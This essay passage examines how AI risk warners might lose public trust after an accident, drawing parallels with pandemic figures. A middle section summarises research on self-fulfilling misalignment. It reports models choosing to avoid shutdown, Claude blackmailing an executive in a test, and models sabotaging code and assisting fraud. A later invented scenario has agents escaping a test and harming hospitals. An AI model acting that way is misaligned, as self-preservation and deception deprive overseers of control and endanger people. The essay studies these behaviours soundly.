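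Warners outside the companies have interests too, though smaller ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. Much like Gates, he is a very rich donor who pays for much of a field and has owned part of a company that stands to gain from it. Hinton and Bengio are less open to the charge of self-interest, since neither runs a leading AI company.

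Some of the sharpest criticism of AI warners comes from people who share their worry. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field, argues that safety researchers played a major part in making AI more capable and helped the three leading companies push ahead "under the banner of safety". Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by getting Altman and others interested in it. The closest parallel among pandemic warners is Daszak, although nobody has shown that the research he funded caused the pandemic. Several leading AI companies, by contrast, did grow out of concern about the technology.

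These interests would matter most after an accident. Several critics already accept that AI is dangerous and blame the people in charge of it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. The Los Angeles Times column says the companies encouraged their agents' behaviour and then stopped watching. On this view, if an executive's prediction comes true, it is an admission that he knew the risk and took it.

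### Party cues

Amodei has already quarreled publicly with Trump, as Fauci did before his standing among Republicans fell. If Republicans follow Trump's cues on AI as they did on COVID-19, their trust in Amodei should fall further than their trust in Hinton or Bengio, whom Trump has mostly ignored.

There are good reasons to expect a weaker effect. Steve Bannon signed the call to ban superintelligence, and most Republicans want safety rules. Trump's signals are also inconsistent, so a supporter who wanted to follow his lead would have trouble knowing what it was. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes him as embracing some regulation by March 2026, with attention to children's safety and electricity prices. In September he signed an accord with Amodei, two weeks after ridiculing him.

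Left-wing opinion is just as divided. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. According to Salon, such fears may be a way for companies to raise money. An article in The Contrarian criticizes Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, for visiting Yudkowsky's institute, and mentions a stalled bipartisan safety bill.

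But support in both parties is little protection against a backlash. Fauci had it too in April 2020, and he lost much of his Republican support within five months. The polls on AI measure support for rules that have not yet affected anyone, and they don't cover the people who would write those rules.

### From warning to deciding

Health officials became much easier to dislike once their advice closed schools and restaurants. No AI rule has restricted daily life in that way. Amodei's proposed speed limits would apply to a few companies, and an ordinary user might notice only that the next model came out later.

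AI executives also have more decision-making power than Fauci had. He could say that governors had closed the schools, but Amodei and Altman already decide which systems to train and when to release them, and they helped shape the promises they signed at the White House. If something goes wrong with a model they chose to release, they cannot claim to have been only advisers.

If companies heed the warnings and slow down, and no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to show whether the caution worked or the danger never existed. The 1976 swine flu scare is a discouraging example from public health. More than 40 million Americans got vaccinated against a pandemic that never came, several hundred of them developed a rare nerve disorder, and the director of the CDC lost his job. People now mock the AI industry for OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, even though that caution did the public no harm.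 A slowdown that led to lost jobs or investment would make people angrier. AI warners can therefore lose trust when people follow their advice and they seem to have been wrong, as well as when people ignore them and they turn out to be right.

### Can a warning help to cause the harm?

AI warners face the accusation that their warnings could help cause the behavior they warn about. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, including stories and research papers about AI that lies or resists its makers, and it might learn from them that this is how an AI behaves. Nobody could make the same accusation against Gates's talk, because viruses do not learn from what people say about them.

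Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, suggested in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that writing about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, might help produce it. He later noted in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that many misbehaviours seen in real models closely match earlier predictions. The writers may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the writing may have helped to produce the behaviour. He called the problem still "pretty hypothetical".

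In the main controlled test, *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the training texts about AI. They described difficult situations to each model and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. They had written training texts to match some of the questions but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

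| Training text | Questions with matching texts | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the most awkward for warners, because removing discussion of AI cut misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points. But the filter removed news reports, evil robots from films and much else as well as warnings, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference was due to warnings from people like Yudkowsky.

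In the study in the third row, Tice and colleagues generated about 7.4 million documents about misbehaving AI (2,780 for each of 2,671 questions), which raised the rate by six points on matching questions and not at all on the others. If every document had an equal effect, a writer with a thousand essays would add less than a thousandth of a point. Real essays have more influence when thousands of people quote them, but a single author's share would still be very small.

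Companies train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, and when instructed to behave well, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one given good examples. Oddly, the model given bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. The models were far smaller than commercial systems and only answered multiple-choice questions, so the results show a tendency but don't establish how a working agent would act.

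Anthropic found signs of the same effect in its own products. In a 2025 experiment, its model Claude ran the email system of an invented company, learned that someone planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. They think that in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on expectations it had most likely picked up from science fiction. In one test, training on texts about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

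Research on the danger can also influence models trained on it. Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in an experiment Anthropic had published, and mentioned the chicken company invented for that experiment. This is better evidence against the warners than any film, because people studying the risk wrote the text. Anthropic says it removed the behaviour with more training.

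The best reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training shapes a model more than web text does, that any one story is "a drop in the ocean", and that companies can clean their data if the effect proves serious. The results from Tice and colleagues go against part of the first claim, since differences in early training survived later training. They support the last claim, because adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Stories about evil machines also don't seem to explain all bad behavior by AI. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) described leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, which sounds more like a dishonest employee than a film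 villain.

The accusation has already appeared in a mild form. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Turner he expected people to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against those who worry about AI. Turner added a note that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that the training was the place to intervene. In May 2026 Anthropic blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil. Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and then added "Maybe me too" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Maybe me too'*).

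Musk was joking, but after a real accident somebody could search old essays for a passage that resembles what the agents did, as people searched for clips of Gates. This time the warning could have contributed to the accident, because the agents' model may have been trained on it. Anyone making that charge would still have to show that the company used the text, that its effect survived later training and that the accident would not have happened otherwise. Even then, the company chose the data. Futurism's *Blame Game* made that objection to Anthropic, accusing it of blaming humanity for the behaviour of its own product.

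Amodei has made a related charge against others who warn about AI. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* quotes his January essay, in which he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief." He may have been thinking more of despair among people than of training data.

### A hypothetical accident

The following case is invented. In 2028, AI agents built by an American company escape from a test and disrupt card payments and hospital systems across the country for nine days. Some patients die. The head of a rival company had predicted such an accident two years earlier, in an essay that gave a date. A Republican president asks him to help write emergency rules. For six months, the rules require a licence to run the most capable agents. His own company already meets the conditions for a licence, but many small firms that depend on these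 agents lose business.

| Explanation | His standing with Republicans | His standing with Democrats | What would show that it is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreknowledge read as intent | A minority suspects him | A minority suspects him | Accusers quote the old essay more than the new rules |
| Party cues | High until the president turns on him | Falls as he comes to seem the president's man | Trust moves after a public quarrel, before any rule changes |
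| Moving from warning to deciding | Falls among those who lose work | Falls among those who lose work | Trust falls furthest in the trades that the rules hurt |
| Money and interests | Falls, with talk of rigged markets | Falls, with talk of corporate power | Trust falls when his company wins its rivals' customers |

Both parties would probably admire him for the first few weeks, as they did Fauci. After that, his reception may be closer to Deborah Birx's. Republicans trusted her far more than Democrats did, and this seems to be largely because she stayed close to Trump. An executive who kept the president's favour could expect a similar split.

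If the president then turned on him, he might lose Republicans without winning Democrats back. Fauci gained Democratic admirers by contradicting Trump, but he did not own a company that was profiting from the emergency. The licence would give Democrats a reason to stay suspicious that was unrelated to the president. This is the main way an AI warner could do worse than Fauci, and it depends on his business interests and the order of events.

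The forecast would change if his own company had caused the accident. Few people would then call him a prophet, and they would treat his essay as evidence of recklessness. It would also change if the warner were a retired academic with no shares and no part in the rules. Only the first two explanations would apply to him, and he would probably face a milder backlash. He might still receive threats, as obscure scientists did during the pandemic.

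### What might protect a warner

Pink and colleagues found that endorsements by Republican politicians slightly raised Republicans' stated willingness to take the COVID-19 vaccine, which is some evidence that people can be persuaded by members of their own party. Bannon might similarly persuade some Republicans that AI is dangerous. But the experiment measured support for the vaccine, not for the scientists behind it, so Amodei could remain as unpopular as before even if Bannon succeeds.

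Warning people in advance about a misleading argument can also work. *Prevention Is Better than Cure* (Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas, 2017) found that arguments against vaccine conspiracy theories raised people's intention to vaccinate an imaginary child only if they read the arguments before the theories. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) found that short videos about manipulation techniques improved YouTube users' ability to recognise the techniques by about 5 per cent.

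The method may make people too suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of games with the same purpose and found that players became more likely to call any news false, but no better at telling true from false. AI companies would also be tempted to use such warnings against fair criticism. For example, inoculating the public against the claim that these companies profit from fear would be a bad idea if the claim is partly true.

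A conversation with an AI system is the most promising treatment for people who already believe a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that such conversations reduced belief by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they repeated the test on 2,193 American believers. In their second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated. Of those who had leaned towards believing, 23 per cent leaned the other way afterwards.

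Evidence seems to account for most of the effect. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual conversation in the same experiment. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and a single written message worked nearly as well as a conversation. The effect did not differ significantly between the parties, although the estimate for Republicans was 4.5 points smaller and the study could have missed a real gap. The researchers measured belief straight afterwards, so the new results don't show how long the effect lasts.

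A chatbot would be an awkward remedy for a theory about AI companies. The treatment still worked on people who distrust AI, but less well, and someone who thinks the industry staged an accident may refuse to discuss it with one of its chatbots. Costello and colleagues suggest that a human with equally good evidence might do as well. Facts can also correct only false beliefs. They could show that Yudkowsky did not plan an accident, but people would still know that Anthropic sells AI.

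There is less direct evidence for making dated forecasts. They let the public check a warner's judgement, as anyone will be able to do with Amodei's forecast about the internet by September 2027. A wrong forecast need not ruin a warner's reputation, since Osterholm kept his audience after the surge he predicted mostly failed to arrive. A correct one may help less than hoped, because people misjudge even how well someone sorts shapes when they know that person's politics. It could also do harm, because the more exactly a forecast comes true, the more it looks like inside knowledge. Publishing the reasoning with the date should help, at least with people who read it.

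Disclosing an interest tends to lower trust at first, and it is most useful when the interest is hidden, such as a donor's shares. Amodei is already publicly known to run Anthropic, so disclosing it would add little. In the experiments on bearers of bad news, participants thought better of a messenger who would benefit from the same outcome they would, which suggests that giving up an interest would do more than declaring it. Hinton did something like this when he left Google before speaking out.

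Some indirect evidence supports keeping warners out of decision-making. Policies tend to get wider support when non-partisan experts propose them, and the pandemic warners who stayed out of the response mostly escaped serious hostility. But Drosten and Osterholm received death threats even though they had no executive power. The separation would also be hard to achieve with AI, because many of the experts work for the AI companies. Outside evaluators could partly solve this problem if someone other than the companies paid them.

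A government could decide now who would write emergency rules after an AI accident and which interests would disqualify them. Then the person who had predicted the accident could give evidence in public, and somebody else could sign the rules. This would be easier to arrange before an accident than after one, but *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is working on what to do when an ambiguous AI failure comes.
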